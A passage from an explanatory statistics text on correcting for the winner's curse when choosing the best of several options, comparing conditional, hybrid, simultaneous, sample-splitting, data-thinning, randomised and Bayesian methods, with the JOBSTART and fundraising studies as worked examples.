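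Positive correlation usually helps. The cut-off from rival j is (Xₖ − Xⱼ)/(1 − bⱼ) below the winner's estimate. When several treatments share a control group and all groups are the same size, bⱼ is 0.5, so the cut-off is twice as far below the winner's estimate as the rival is. In the two-option example, a runner-up that trails by 2 would then give a lower bound of 0.35 instead of 0.06.

The method also covers a target that differs from the measure used for choosing, such as the effect on women at the site with the best overall result. Let Yₖ be the estimate of the target, and let sⱼ be the covariance of Xⱼ and Yₖ. Then

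Zⱼ = Xⱼ − (sⱼ/variance of Yₖ) × Yₖ

and each rival gives the limit

(variance of Yₖ) × (Zⱼ − Zₖ)/(sₖ − sⱼ)

This is a lower limit on Yₖ if sⱼ is below sₖ and an upper limit if sⱼ is above sₖ. When the sites are independent and each has equal numbers of women and men, the cut-off for women is 1.4 times as far away as the cut-off for all participants, each measured in its own standard errors. Selection therefore distorts the estimate for women less, and the correction is smaller.

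### Building the hybrid

Andrews and colleagues limit the effect of near ties by ruling out extreme true values in advance. To do this, they set aside a small part β of the permitted error α, using β = 0.5% when α is 5%.

They begin with a simultaneous interval at the stricter level β:

Xₖ − cσₖ to Xₖ + cσₖ

Here c is chosen so that the largest absolute error, in standard errors, exceeds it with probability β. For two independent options c is 3.02, and for ten it is 3.48. The interval contains the true value with probability at least 99.5%.

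The hybrid method then repeats the conditional calculation on the assumption that vₖ lies in this interval, so Xₖ must be within cσₖ of vₖ as well as above the runner-up's estimate. For a candidate value v, the normal distribution is cut off below at u or v − cσₖ, whichever is higher, and above at v + cσₖ. These cut-offs move with v, so any candidate more than cσₖ from Xₖ is impossible, and the bound can't fall below Xₖ − cσₖ.

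The assumption can be false, so they make the remaining error probability slightly smaller than α. The one-sided bound is the value of v at which the chance of an estimate at least as high as Xₖ, given the two cut-offs, equals

(α − β)/(1 − β)

With the default values this is 4.52%. The two-sided interval puts half of it on each side.

When the assumption is true, the bound holds with probability 1 − (α − β)/(1 − β), which simplifies to (1 − α)/(1 − β). The assumption is true with probability at least 1 − β. Multiplying the two gives

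Pr(the bound holds) ≥ (1 − β) × (1 − α)/(1 − β) = 1 − α

For the two-sided interval, the coverage is also at most (1 − α)/(1 − β), or 95.5%, so the interval is only slightly conservative. The hybrid version of the corrected estimate is almost median-unbiased, because its chance of being too high differs from 50% by at most 0.25 percentage points.

The table gives the one-sided 95% lower bounds in the two-option example, where the winner's estimate is 2.

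| Runner-up trails by | Ordinary | Simultaneous | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | −28 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The number of options matters more for the simultaneous bound. With ten options and the same winner and runner-up, the conditional bounds would not change, but the simultaneous bound would fall to −0.57. The hybrid bounds would be about −1.5, 0.00 and 0.30. With a near tie, the simultaneous bound is still the best valid one in this comparison.

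With independent errors, the conditional and hybrid lower bounds are both higher than the simultaneous one when the lead exceeds about 2.0 standard errors for two options, 1.3 for ten and 1.0 for 100. An analyst can't choose whichever bound is highest after seeing the lead, because the highest of several 95% lower bounds can exceed the true loss more than 5% of the time.

A smaller β brings the hybrid closer to the conditional method, so its bounds are tighter for clear leaders but looser for near ties. With the default β, the two-sided margin for a clear leader is at most 2.0025 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. The one-sided margin is at most 1.69, compared with 1.645.

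A simpler way to combine the methods is to intersect a simultaneous interval at error level β with a conditional one at α − β. This is also valid, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the conditional interval needs a slightly higher confidence level than in the hybrid, and that the intersection can end exactly at the edge of the simultaneous interval, which the hybrid never does. When the runner-up trails by 2 in the example, the intersection gives a lower bound of −0.01, compared with 0.03 for the hybrid.

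A one-sided first step improves the hybrid for readers who want only a lower limit. The standard starting interval uses part of β on the favourable side, which they don't need. The coverage argument still holds if the first step is a one-sided simultaneous bound at level β, which assumes only that Xₖ is at most cσₖ above vₖ. With two options, c is then 2.81 instead of 3.02. The three bounds in the table become about −0.8, 0.06 and 0.33, all better than the standard hybrid bounds.

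### San Jose after correction

For San Jose, JOBSTART's clear leader, the methods give these estimates and two-sided 95% intervals.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 |
| Simultaneous (projection) | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |

The simultaneous interval is 47% longer than the conventional one, while the conditional and hybrid intervals are only 2% and 4% longer.

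Atlanta, the runner-up, trailed by three of San Jose's standard errors. If San Jose's true effect were near the top of the conventional interval, its estimate would almost never fall below Atlanta's, so the cut-off has little effect and the upper limit moves by only a dollar. If the true effect were $3,615, the bottom of that interval, the estimate would fall below Atlanta's about 15% of the time. The cut-off removes those cases, which makes high estimates slightly more common among the wins, so the lower limit drops by $130.

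The one-sided 95% lower limit on San Jose's true effect is about $4,010 with the conditional method and $3,940 with the hybrid, compared with $4,086 for the ordinary limit and $2,571 for the simultaneous one. Unlike the zoom correction, the conditional and hybrid methods can improve on the simultaneous limit without ruling out any rival.

The corrected limits would be much lower if the result had passed a stricter filter. If a press office announced only estimated gains above $5,000, as in the earlier example, San Jose's estimate would have had to exceed $5,000, not just Atlanta's $2,093. The cut-off would be only one standard error below the estimate, and the conditional lower limit would fall from $4,010 to about $1,910.

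The replication results still look surprising after the correction. If the true effect has not changed, the difference between the follow-up and original estimates averages zero before selection. Andrews and colleagues apply the conditional method to this difference. Their forecast is the range of follow-up results compatible with an average difference of zero. The conditional 95% forecast is $2,609 to $10,449 for all 12 replication sites and $634 to $12,436 for the four that implemented the full model. The actual estimates, −$1,135 and −$1,556, are well below these ranges. The simultaneous interval gives a less clear conclusion, because it overlaps the ordinary interval for the four sites but not the one for all 12.

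They also check whether errors in the reconstructed standard errors could explain the significant difference. All the JOBSTART standard errors would have to be at least 72% larger before the difference stopped being significant at the 5% level. San Jose's standard error would then be about $2,573, and its estimate would no longer be significant at the 1% level, as MDRC originally reported it to be.

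### How long the intervals usually are

Andrews and colleagues simulated comparisons of 2, 10 and 50 options with standard errors of 1, where one option was better than the rest and the rest were equally good. The conditional interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous one whenever the best option's true advantage exceeded four standard errors, but it could be much longer when the advantage was small. With 10 or 50 options, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous one for every size of advantage they tried.

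The simulations based on JOBSTART gave similar results. The hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval at every scaling factor, including zero, where no programme has any effect. Conditional intervals were much longer than simultaneous ones at low scaling factors, because the two leading estimates were often close. The difference was greater at the 95th percentile of length. The same problem affects the neighbourhood study in the next two sections, where the conditional intervals averaged 19 percentile points of income and the hybrid ones 3.3.

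These comparisons use the interval's full length, but a shorter interval does not always have a higher lower limit. A fundraising experiment by Karlan and List is an example. They sent letters to 50,083 past donors to a political charity. A third of the donors got a standard letter, and the rest got one of 36 letters offering to match their donations on various terms. The best letter offered to match each dollar, up to a total of $100,000, and asked for 25% more than the person's largest past gift. It raised an average of $1.52 per person contacted, and the runner-up raised $1.51.

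| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous (projection) | none | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

The hybrid interval is the shortest, but its lower limit is less than half the simultaneous one. Someone who only needed a lower bound on what the letter would raise would do better with the simultaneous interval. Both corrected intervals lie entirely below the winner's estimate, because a lead of about 0.03 standard errors is smaller than expected even if that estimate were exactly right.

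The conditional lower limit is negative, which is impossible because a letter can't raise less than nothing before mailing costs. Andrews and colleagues replace negative values with zero. The hybrid estimate of $0.20 is possible but hard to believe. The standard letter raised $0.81 per person and the matching letters averaged $0.92, so the best-looking matching letter is unlikely to raise only $0.20. The hybrid method doesn't take this into account because it uses the rivals' estimates only to work out the cut-off. Methods that start from a prior distribution can use those estimates to judge which values are plausible.

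Andrews and colleagues also drew 10,000 new samples from the donation data, treating the original estimates as the true values. Thirty-one of the 37 letters won in at least one sample.

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 92% | $1.88 |
| Simultaneous | 100% | $3.08 |
| Conditional | 97% | $5.91 |
| Hybrid | 97% | $2.56 |

The conventional estimate was too high in nearly every sample. Its interval still contained the true value 92% of the time because the standard errors were large.

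The hybrid method gives shorter intervals but loses the conditional guarantee. In another set of JOBSTART simulations, Andrews and colleagues reversed the true effects so that San Jose was the worst site. It still won occasionally, and in those cases the hybrid and simultaneous intervals covered its true effect less than 95% of the time. Only the conditional interval kept its coverage. In the fundraising simulations, the hybrid covered at least 97% for each of the 12 letters that won most often, but that result is specific to those data.

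### What the methods assume

The conditional and hybrid methods assume, as ordinary confidence intervals do, that the estimates are approximately normal. The donation data are a hard case for this assumption, because only about 20 of the roughly 930 people who received each matching letter gave anything. The corrected estimates were too high in 43% of the samples instead of 50%. The conditional method relies on the normal approximation most heavily in near ties, where its lower bound can be 30 standard errors below the estimate. A bound that low depends on the exact shape of the distribution so far out that nobody could check it.

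The analyst must also estimate the variances and covariances well. For m options, there are m(m + 1)/2 of them, or 703 for the 37 letters. In a randomised trial with separate groups, the covariances are zero, so the analyst needs only the m standard errors. The method also requires that no two estimates be perfectly positively correlated, since the winner might then not be unique.

The large-sample proofs keep the number of options fixed as the sample grows. Under that condition, Andrews and colleagues show that the error in coverage shrinks to zero uniformly, so near ties can't keep it large at every sample size. They leave the case where the number of options grows with the sample for future work. An analyst comparing thousands of options with modest samples therefore has less assurance than one comparing 13 sites.

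The conditional and hybrid methods also require the chooser to have followed the stated rule, because they calculate the cut-off from it. The simultaneous bound holds for any way of choosing. If the official passes over the top site because it is too expensive and picks the second, the calculation for a winner gives the wrong cut-off. Neufeld and colleagues warn that full conditional inference is unlikely to suit a selection made through unrecorded exploration of the data, because nobody can write down the event to condition on.

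JOBSTART doesn't fit the rule exactly, because the Department of Labor also considered San Jose's success in the trial with single mothers, which Andrews and colleagues leave out of their model. San Jose's lead is large enough that a moderately different rule would probably change little, but such details would matter if the lead were smaller.

### Losers and several winners

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2022) extends these methods to lower-ranked options. The estimate for the third-placed option, for example, lies between those of the second and fourth. With independent errors, and conditional on the option's rank and those two estimates, its own estimate has a normal distribution cut off at those two values. It may be too high or too low on average, depending on which neighbour is closer and where the true value lies.

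The option in last place has only an upper cut-off, so its estimate is too low on average. Near ties can make its conditional bound very loose, as they do for the top option. In JOBSTART, Chicago Commons came last with an estimate of −$1,417, only $47 below the Hartford site. Given that it came last, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true effect is about $300,000 over two years, which is too high to help anyone decide whether to close the site.

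Reporting intervals for several winners at once is harder. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility*, consider cases such as reporting the top fifth of a list or every statistically significant result. If the intervals must all be correct at once, conditional on the whole selection, the analyst has to work with the joint distribution of the winners' estimates, which is a multivariate normal restricted to a region with many flat sides. The analyst must then calculate probabilities over that region for every combination of candidate values, which quickly becomes impractical. The hybrid method has the same difficulty. The analyst could divide the permitted error among separate hybrid intervals, but Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh consider this too conservative and, with many options and winners, computationally infeasible.

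One proposed alternative is a two-step method with unconditional coverage. It first sets a lower limit on the true gap between every pair of options by subtracting from each observed gap the largest difference between two errors that is plausible at a small error probability β. It then simulates new errors many times and, in each simulation, keeps only the errors of options that could have won given those limits. The critical value is the 1 − α + β quantile of the largest kept error. Options that are clearly behind rarely win in the simulations, so they hardly affect the margin. The method resembles locally simultaneous inference, but it uses each option's probability of winning as well as the list of possible winners.

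One simulation had five options and two selections, each with its own clear winner. The simultaneous intervals covered both true values 98% of the time and the two-step intervals 95.5%, against a target of 95%. At worst, the two-step interval is slightly longer than the simultaneous one, because its first step uses β of the allowed error rate.

Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh apply the method to six studies of microcredit, which found different effects on households in different countries. Four of the estimates were statistically significant by the usual standard. After the correction, the effects in Bosnia (0.193) and Morocco (0.194) remain significant, but those in Mexico and Mongolia do not.

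This result depends on how the margins are set. All four corrected intervals extend about 0.188 on each side, although the standard errors range from 0.008 in Mongolia to 0.09 in Morocco. If the margins were proportional to the standard errors, the simultaneous correction for six independent studies would be 2.63 standard errors. Bosnia's estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero, Morocco's 2.2 and Mexico's 2.0, so only Mongolia's small negative effect, at 4.1, would remain significant. A single margin for all studies is valid, but it makes the interval for the most precise study as wide as the interval for the least precise.

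For a single winner, Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh recommend starting the hybrid from their two-step interval instead of the simultaneous one. Zrnic and Fithian propose starting from the zoom correction for the same purpose.

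## Choosing on part of the data or on noisier data

Conditional bounds become very loose in near ties because the choice uses up almost all the information about the winner. An analyst can prevent this by keeping some information out of the choice, most simply by choosing with one part of the sample and computing the bound from the rest. Adding random noise to the estimates before choosing has much the same effect, and it works even when the analyst has only one estimate per option. Both methods give a bound with conditional coverage and a reasonable margin, but the chosen option is worse on average than one chosen using all the data without added noise.

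### Sample splitting

Suppose a district randomly splits the pupils in its reading trial in half. It picks the programme with the largest gain in the first half, then estimates that programme's gain from the second half alone. The ordinary one-sided limit, Xₖ − 1.645σₖ, is valid if both Xₖ and σₖ come from the second half.

Once the first half of the data is fixed, the choice is fixed too, say programme i, and the second half is independent of it. The ordinary limit for programme i therefore holds in 95% of repetitions of the second half. This is true for every first half that leads to programme i, so it is true on average over them, which is conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues, who trace the practice back at least to a 1975 paper by Cox, point out that the argument doesn't depend on the selection rule. The analyst can explore the first half in any way, without keeping a record,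 and still get a valid bound.

Splitting the data solves the problem of the developer who adjusts a classifier after seeing its test results. In the earlier example, a hospital tested 20 classifiers on 2,000 cases, and the KL bound on a winner with a 10% error rate was 12.5%. If the developer uses 1,000 cases for choosing and adjusting, and the final classifier errs on 10% of the other 1,000, the KL bound is again 12.5%. The bounds match exactly because log(20/0.05)/2,000 equals log(1/0.05)/1,000. With more than 20 candidates, splitting gives the tighter bound for the same observed error rate. With a million possible classifiers, the corrected bound was 14.3%, and splitting still gives 12.5%. But the observed rate will usually be a little higher on the fresh cases, because the choice did not favour classifiers that got lucky on them.

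### What splitting costs

Splitting the data gives a cleaner estimate of the chosen option's effect but a worse choice, because the choice rests on less data. Andrews and colleagues measured this in their JOBSTART simulations, using half the data to pick a site and half to estimate its effect. At their preferred scaling factor, the chosen site's true effect was $514 lower on average than with all the data, a loss of over 26%. This implies averages of just under $2,000 for the full-data choice and about $1,450 for the half-data choice. Regret rose by nearly 40%.

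The margin also grows, because when a share f of the sample is used to make the choice, the standard error from the remaining data is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − f). With a half split, the one-sided margin is 2.33 full-sample standard errors instead of 1.645. This is about the same as the simultaneous margin for five options, but it does not grow with the number of options.

Split-sample intervals do not get shorter when the winner is obvious. A clear leader would win with far less than half the data, but the interval still leaves out all the data set aside for choosing, including information the choice did not need. Neufeld and colleagues ran simulations with regression trees, which divide people into groups with similar outcomes, and found that the non-randomised conditional intervals became shorter as the real differences grew, while the split-sample intervals did not.

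### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting is meant to avoid wasting data by using every part of the sample for both choosing and estimating. The analyst divides the sample into, say, five equal folds. For each fold, the analyst picks the best-looking option using the other four, which hold 80% of the data, and estimates its value on the fold left out. The final figure is the average of the five estimates.

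But the five choices can differ. Suppose programme A truly raises scores by 10 points and programme B by 8, and that A wins in three folds and B in two. The cross-fitted figure then estimates 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points, which is neither programme's true effect. If the district adopts B because it looks best in the full sample, a lower limit of 9 points would be correct for the average and wrong for B. Cross-fitting estimates how well the choosing procedure performs when it uses 80% of the data, which is useful for evaluating the procedure but does not bound the loss of the option adopted.

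When all five folds choose the same option, the average of the five held-out estimates equals that option's full-sample estimate, with no correction for selection. Cross-fitting removes the bias on average over all repetitions, including those where the folds disagree, but does not guarantee this conditional on which option won. The held-out estimates also depend on one another, because each fold's data are used in choosing the option for the other four, so the ordinary standard error of an average may not apply.

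Averaging over many random splits raises the same question of what the average estimates. Abadie, Chingos and West (2013), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, analysed leave-one-out and repeated split-sample estimators for trials that group participants by predicted outcome. They showed that predicting outcomes from all the controls, then using the same controls to estimate each group's effect, can cause substantial bias.

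### Splitting a single estimate in two

Sample splitting requires the individual observations, which are no longer accessible for JOBSTART, so an analyst has only the 13 estimates and their reconstructed standard errors. If the errors are normal, the analyst can still split each estimate into two independent ones, a technique called data thinning.

For each option, a computer draws a standard normal number ζᵢ that has nothing to do with the data. The analyst picks a positive constant c and computes

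Aᵢ = Xᵢ + cσᵢζᵢ

Bᵢ = Xᵢ − σᵢζᵢ/c

Both average vᵢ, because ζᵢ averages zero. Their covariance is the variance of Xᵢ minus the variance of the added noise, since the factors c and 1/c cancel:

σᵢ² − c × (1/c) × σᵢ² = 0

Normal variables that come from the same independent normal draws and have zero covariance are independent. The analyst can therefore choose the option with the largest Aᵢ and apply the ordinary limit to its B:

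vₖ ≥ Bₖ − 1.645σₖ√(1 + 1/c²)

The variance of Aᵢ is σᵢ²(1 + c²), so the choice uses a share 1/(1 + c²) of the information and the bound uses the rest. Setting c = 1 corresponds to splitting the data in half. If the errors of different options are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations.

Unlike sample splitting, this method depends on knowing the standard errors. If the analyst underestimates them, the added noise is too small to cancel the covariance, so A and B are positively correlated and some of the winner's curse remains.

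The table shows the trade-off for ten programmes, one of which raises scores by 3 points while the others have no effect. Every estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The last row uses all the data to choose a programme, then applies the simultaneous bound to the winner.

| Share of information used to choose | Chance of choosing the best | Average true value of the chosen programme | One-sided margin | Average lower limit |
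|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 1.53 | 1.90 | −0.37 |
| 50% | 71% | 2.13 | 2.33 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 83% | 2.49 | 3.29 | −0.80 |
| 90% | 88% | 2.63 | 5.20 | −2.57 |
| 100%, simultaneous bound | 90% | 2.71 | 2.57 | 0.49 |

Using more of the information for the choice gives a better programme but a wider margin. Using about half gives the best lower limit here, though someone who cares mostly about the programme would use more. The simultaneous bound does better on both the programme and the lower limit. Its margin is wider than that of the half split, but it starts from an estimate that is too high by 0.35 points on average, which raises the lower limit. In this example, splitting makes sense only for readers who need conditional coverage or can't list the options that were in the running.

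Thinning also works for several other kinds of data, including Poisson counts, but not for a single yes-or-no outcome. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative, data fission, which splits the data into two parts that may depend on each other, as long as the distribution of one given the other is known. The analyst then computes the bound from that conditional distribution, and this can be difficult.

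### Recovering the information the choice did not use

Thinning discards Aₖ after the choice, although the choice uses little of the information in Aₖ when one option wins clearly. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, proposed choosing with noisy data, then using all the original data for inference, conditional on the choice. They report that tests are more powerful after a randomised choice, and that methods based on the normal approximation carry over to inference after selection.

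The gain comes from removing the sharp cut-off. Without noise, a narrow win leaves the winner's estimate pressed against u, the runner-up's estimate. With noise, the same option might have won from slightly below u or lost from slightly above. For two independent options with standard errors of 1, the chance that option k wins with an estimate of x is

W(x) = Φ((x − u)/(c√2))

Given the win and the runner-up's estimate, the density of Xₖ is its usual normal density multiplied by W and rescaled to integrate to 1. The lower limit comes from this distribution in the same way as without noise.

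The next table returns to the earlier example in which the winner's estimate is 2. It gives the 95% lower limits without noise and with two amounts of noise, assuming the noisy choice still picks the leader. It also gives the chance that the noisy choice picks the runner-up instead.

| Runner-up trails by | Limit, no noise | Limit, c = 0.5 | Limit, c = 1 | Runner-up chosen, c = 0.5 | Runner-up chosen, c = 1 |
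|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −28 | −1.6 | −0.45 | 44% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0% | 0.2% |

The smaller amount of noise removes most of the damage in a near tie and does little harm elsewhere. With c = 1, the near-tie limit is higher than the hybrid method's −1.0 and keeps the conditional guarantee that the hybrid lacks, though the simultaneous limit of 0.05 is still better there. The noise changes the choice in a near tie almost half the time, but the two estimates differ by only a tenth of a standard error.

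Data carving applies the same idea to sample splitting. The analyst chooses an option using part of the sample, then does inference with the whole sample, conditional on that choice. Neufeld and colleagues note that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting. But carving and randomised conditional inference both require working out a new conditional distribution for each selection rule, whereas splitting and thinning work with any rule.

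### Intervals widened after a randomised choice

Randomising the choice also lets us keep the ordinary estimate and widen its interval by less than the full simultaneous correction, because noise makes the choice depend less on the data. Zrnic and Jordan proposed such an interval in 2023. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* compares it with a fission interval for the same choice. The comparison takes many independent normal estimates whose true values are all zero, adds noise from the Laplace distribution (more sharply peaked than the normal, with heavier tails), and picks the largest.

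The fission intervals were much narrower for every number of options and every amount of noise. To check whether a better widening method could match them, the paper computed an "oracle" interval, the narrowest interval that is centred on the chosen option's original estimate and reaches the required coverage. This interval requires the true values, so nobody could use it in practice. With 100 options, the oracle interval was still wider on average than the fission interval.

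The widened interval is centred on the chosen option's original estimate, which is still biased. With 100 equally good options and normal noise as large as the original errors (c = 1), that estimate is too high by 1.77 standard errors on average, compared with 2.51 without noise. A symmetric interval has to be wide enough to reach down to the true value, so it extends just as far above the estimate, where the extra width isn't needed. The thinned estimate Bₖ has no bias.

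This advantage does not carry over to one-sided bounds. In the same example, the simultaneous lower limit is 3.28 standard errors below an estimate that is on average 1.77 too high, so it falls an average of 1.51 below the true value, compared with 2.33 for the thinned limit. With a clear leader, the thinned limit is closer, at 2.33 below the true value compared with 3.28 for the simultaneous limit. The paper's result is also specific to picking a single winner from independent estimates. In its two regression examples, the oracle interval was the narrowest, although no available method could match it.

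### Exponential randomisation

Someone who adds noise has to decide how much. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, let the analyst set a limit on how much the choice may suffer and derive the amount of randomness from that. For a single winner among m options, the computer picks option i with probability

exp(Xᵢ/(τs)) / Σⱼ exp(Xⱼ/(τs))

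Here s is the standard deviation of the m estimates (with a tiny constant added in case they are all equal), and τ is a "temperature" that controls the randomness. When τ is near zero, the rule almost always picks the option with the highest estimate. Dividing by s scales the rule to the data, so a given τ has the same effect whether the estimates are in dollars or test points.

The analyst chooses a regret budget q and sets τ = q/log m. The chosen option's estimate then falls short of the highest estimate by at most q × s on average. This bounds regret in the observed estimates, not in the true values. To choose the top k options, the rule picks a whole set at once, and m becomes the number of possible sets. A recursive formula avoids listing them all.

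The formula gives the exact probability of every choice, so the analyst doesn't have to derive a cut-off. The analyst multiplies the normal density of the winner's estimate by the probability of choosing that option, holding fixed the part of the other estimates that is independent of the winner's estimate, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. One numerical integral then gives a p-value, an interval or a one-sided limit for the winner.

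With q = 1 on the JOBSTART table, the rule picks San Jose 99.2% of the time. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall is $1,980, but the actual average is about $40. When the rule picks San Jose, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the true effect is about $3,930, compared with $4,010 for the non-randomised conditional limit and $3,940 for the hybrid.

The coverage is exact if the estimates are normal with known variances and covariances. Otherwise it is approximately correct in large samples, if each estimate behaves like an average of independent terms with thin tails and the score used for choosing is a smooth function of the estimates. Earlier randomised methods also required that the observed choice not be too improbable, and Bakshi and colleagues remove that condition.

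They tested the method in four simulated settings, always selecting the top three options with q = 1. The clinical-trial setting has ten dose levels with 100 patients each and a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery. The leaderboard setting has ten players who each play every other player ten times, with draws allowed, and ranks them by a version of the Bradley–Terry score. The third setting uses normal data with 20 options, and the fourth compares the importance of ten features in a prediction model. In each setting, the third-best option was either close to the fourth (0.3 standard errors of the difference) or clearly ahead (2 standard errors).

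The randomised choice had low regret throughout, while choosing on half the data led to much higher regret. All the methods had at least about 95% coverage on average over the choices. According to the paper, the randomised intervals were the shortest valid ones in every setting. They were also no longer than the zoom intervals, which lack the conditional guarantee. The table shows how much longer the non-randomised conditional intervals were.

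| Setting | Third and fourth close | Third clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 453% longer | 99% longer |
| Clinical trial | 70% longer | 19% longer |
| Leaderboard | 102% longer | 30% longer |
| Feature importance | 254% longer | 134% longer |

These percentages compare average lengths. The average length of non-randomised conditional intervals can be infinite in theory, so a few extremely wide intervals may account for much of the difference. The regret figures also favour the method somewhat, because they measure distance from the full-data choice rather than the true value lost. The simulations omit the hybrid method, which is the strongest alternative for readers who can accept unconditional coverage.

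In a further simulation, one of the 20 options had a true value of zero but ten times the variance of most others, so it sometimes reached the top three by luck. When it did, the zoom interval covered its true value less often than stated, while the randomised interval, which has the conditional guarantee, kept its 95% coverage.

### When two analysts choose differently

Two analysts using the same data and rule but different random numbers can choose different options. This is awkward for an official who has to explain why one town got the programme and another did not. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* acknowledges reasons to want a choice without randomness.

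How often it happens depends on the lead and the rule. If analysts thinned the JOBSTART estimates with c = 1, each would pick San Jose about 92% of the time, and two of them would disagree about 15% of the time. With the exponential rule and q = 1, they would disagree less than 2% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues prove a general limit, which for a single winner is

Pr(the choice differs from the highest estimate) ≤ (m − 1) × exp(−lead/(τs))

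The lead is the gap between the two highest estimates. For San Jose, the limit on disagreement is 3.7%. In a near tie the limit is uninformative and disagreement is common. The top two fundraising letters were only a cent apart, so any appreciable noise would often change which one is chosen. But disagreement is frequent mainly where the estimates give little reason to prefer one option. Sample splitting has the same defect, since two analysts who divide the sample at random can end up with different winners.

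Analysts can make the result reproducible by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the computer's draws, before they see the data, and publishing it. This also prevents the more serious problem of analysts drawing repeatedly and reporting the most favorable result. If one option is so far ahead that it wins every time, and an analyst thins the data ten times with c = 1 and reports the highest of the ten lower limits, that limit exceeds the true value about 25% of the time instead of 5%, and a reader who sees only the final report could not detect this.

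Publishing the random seed does not help someone who is unwilling to accept a worse option. In the decision model of Andrews and colleagues, the quality of the choice has absolute priority over the quality of the report, which rules out splitting the sample or adding noise whenever doing so makes the choice worse. A firm testing many small variants may give up a little quality for a reliable forecast, but a hospital choosing a treatment probably should not.

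## Adjusting the estimate with a prior distribution or by resampling

The hybrid estimate for the best-looking fundraising letter was hard to believe because the method ignores the evidence from the other letters about which values are plausible. A Bayesian analysis includes such knowledge through a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of similar options vary. Resampling methods instead simulate the choice many times to estimate how much it exaggerates the chosen option's value. Both can give more accurate estimates than the hybrid, but their bounds have weaker guarantees.

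### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose the true values of options like these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the estimate Xᵢ to give a posterior distribution for the true value, which is also normal, with

mean = μ + w(Xᵢ − μ)

standard deviation = σᵢ√w

where w = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences. A noisier estimate gets a smaller weight, so its posterior mean lies closer to μ.

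For example, a district knows from many past trials that reading programmes raise scores by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The winner of a new trial has an estimated gain of 12 points, with a standard error of 4. The weight on the new estimate is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the posterior mean is 4 + 0.36 × 8 = 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The 95% lower limit on the programme's gain is 6.9 − 1.645 × 2.4 = 2.9, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary limit. Since loss is the negative of the gain, the 95% upper limit on the programme's loss is −2.9.

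Shrinkage can also change which programme is chosen. A rival programme with an estimate of 9 and a standard error of 1 has a posterior mean of 8.5, so a Bayesian would adopt it instead.

### Why learning which option won changes nothing

In his 1994 paper, Dawid pointed out that "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" whether the analyst picked that quantity before or after seeing the data. The posterior already takes every estimate into account, and the estimates determine which option won, so learning the winner adds no information.

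Senn illustrated this with a simulation. He drew ten true values from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, added errors with variance 4, and repeated this 1,000 times. In half the runs he kept one of the ten options at random, and in the other half he kept the one with the highest estimate. The formula gives a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The slope of the true values against the estimates was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the winners, so the same correction suited both groups even though the winners had higher estimates.

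Andrews and colleagues give a short general proof. For any estimates, the posterior mean has an average error of zero under the prior. Its average error is therefore also zero over any set of outcomes defined by the estimates, such as those in which option 3 wins. By the same reasoning, the lower limit holds 95% of the time given any winner, so it has conditional coverage under the prior.

This guarantee holds on average over true values drawn from the prior. The coverage requirements in earlier sections had to hold for every set of true values, and the posterior limit can fail that stricter requirement badly. For example, there might be ten options with independent errors, a standard error of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1.

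| True value of all ten options | How often the winner's 95% lower limit is too high |
|---|---|
| One prior standard deviation above the prior mean | 0.4% |
| Equal to the prior mean | 9.6% |
| One prior standard deviation below the prior mean | 62% |

If the ten values are independent draws from the prior, they will almost never all be poor. But options often share a developer, a design or a chemical structure, and in that case all ten may well be poor.

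Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why the standard analysis can't allow for this. Stating a complete normal prior is like having already seen the true values of thousands of treatments, so the other nine in the current experiment add no information. He suggests a hierarchical prior, in which the options belong to a class whose average is uncertain. The other options' results are then evidence about the class.

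In one of Senn's examples, the prior variance is 1, the error variance is 0.5, the winner's estimate is 3 and its rivals average 1. If the true values are independent, the winner's posterior mean is 2 however many rivals there are. If all the prior variance lies between classes, so that options within a class are equally good, the posterior mean is 1.6 with one rival and 1.0 with 99. If only a fifth lies between classes, 99 rivals raise the posterior mean to 2.2, because their average of 1 suggests that the class is better than the prior mean. A single experiment contains only one class, so the analyst can't estimate this split from it and has to get it from elsewhere. In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid said that selection can leave the sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated".

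A Bayesian does have to adjust when the report omits some of the data. In another of Senn's examples, someone splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples of 20 and reports only the highest average. All ten samples measure the same true value, so the nine unreported averages are also evidence about it.

### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

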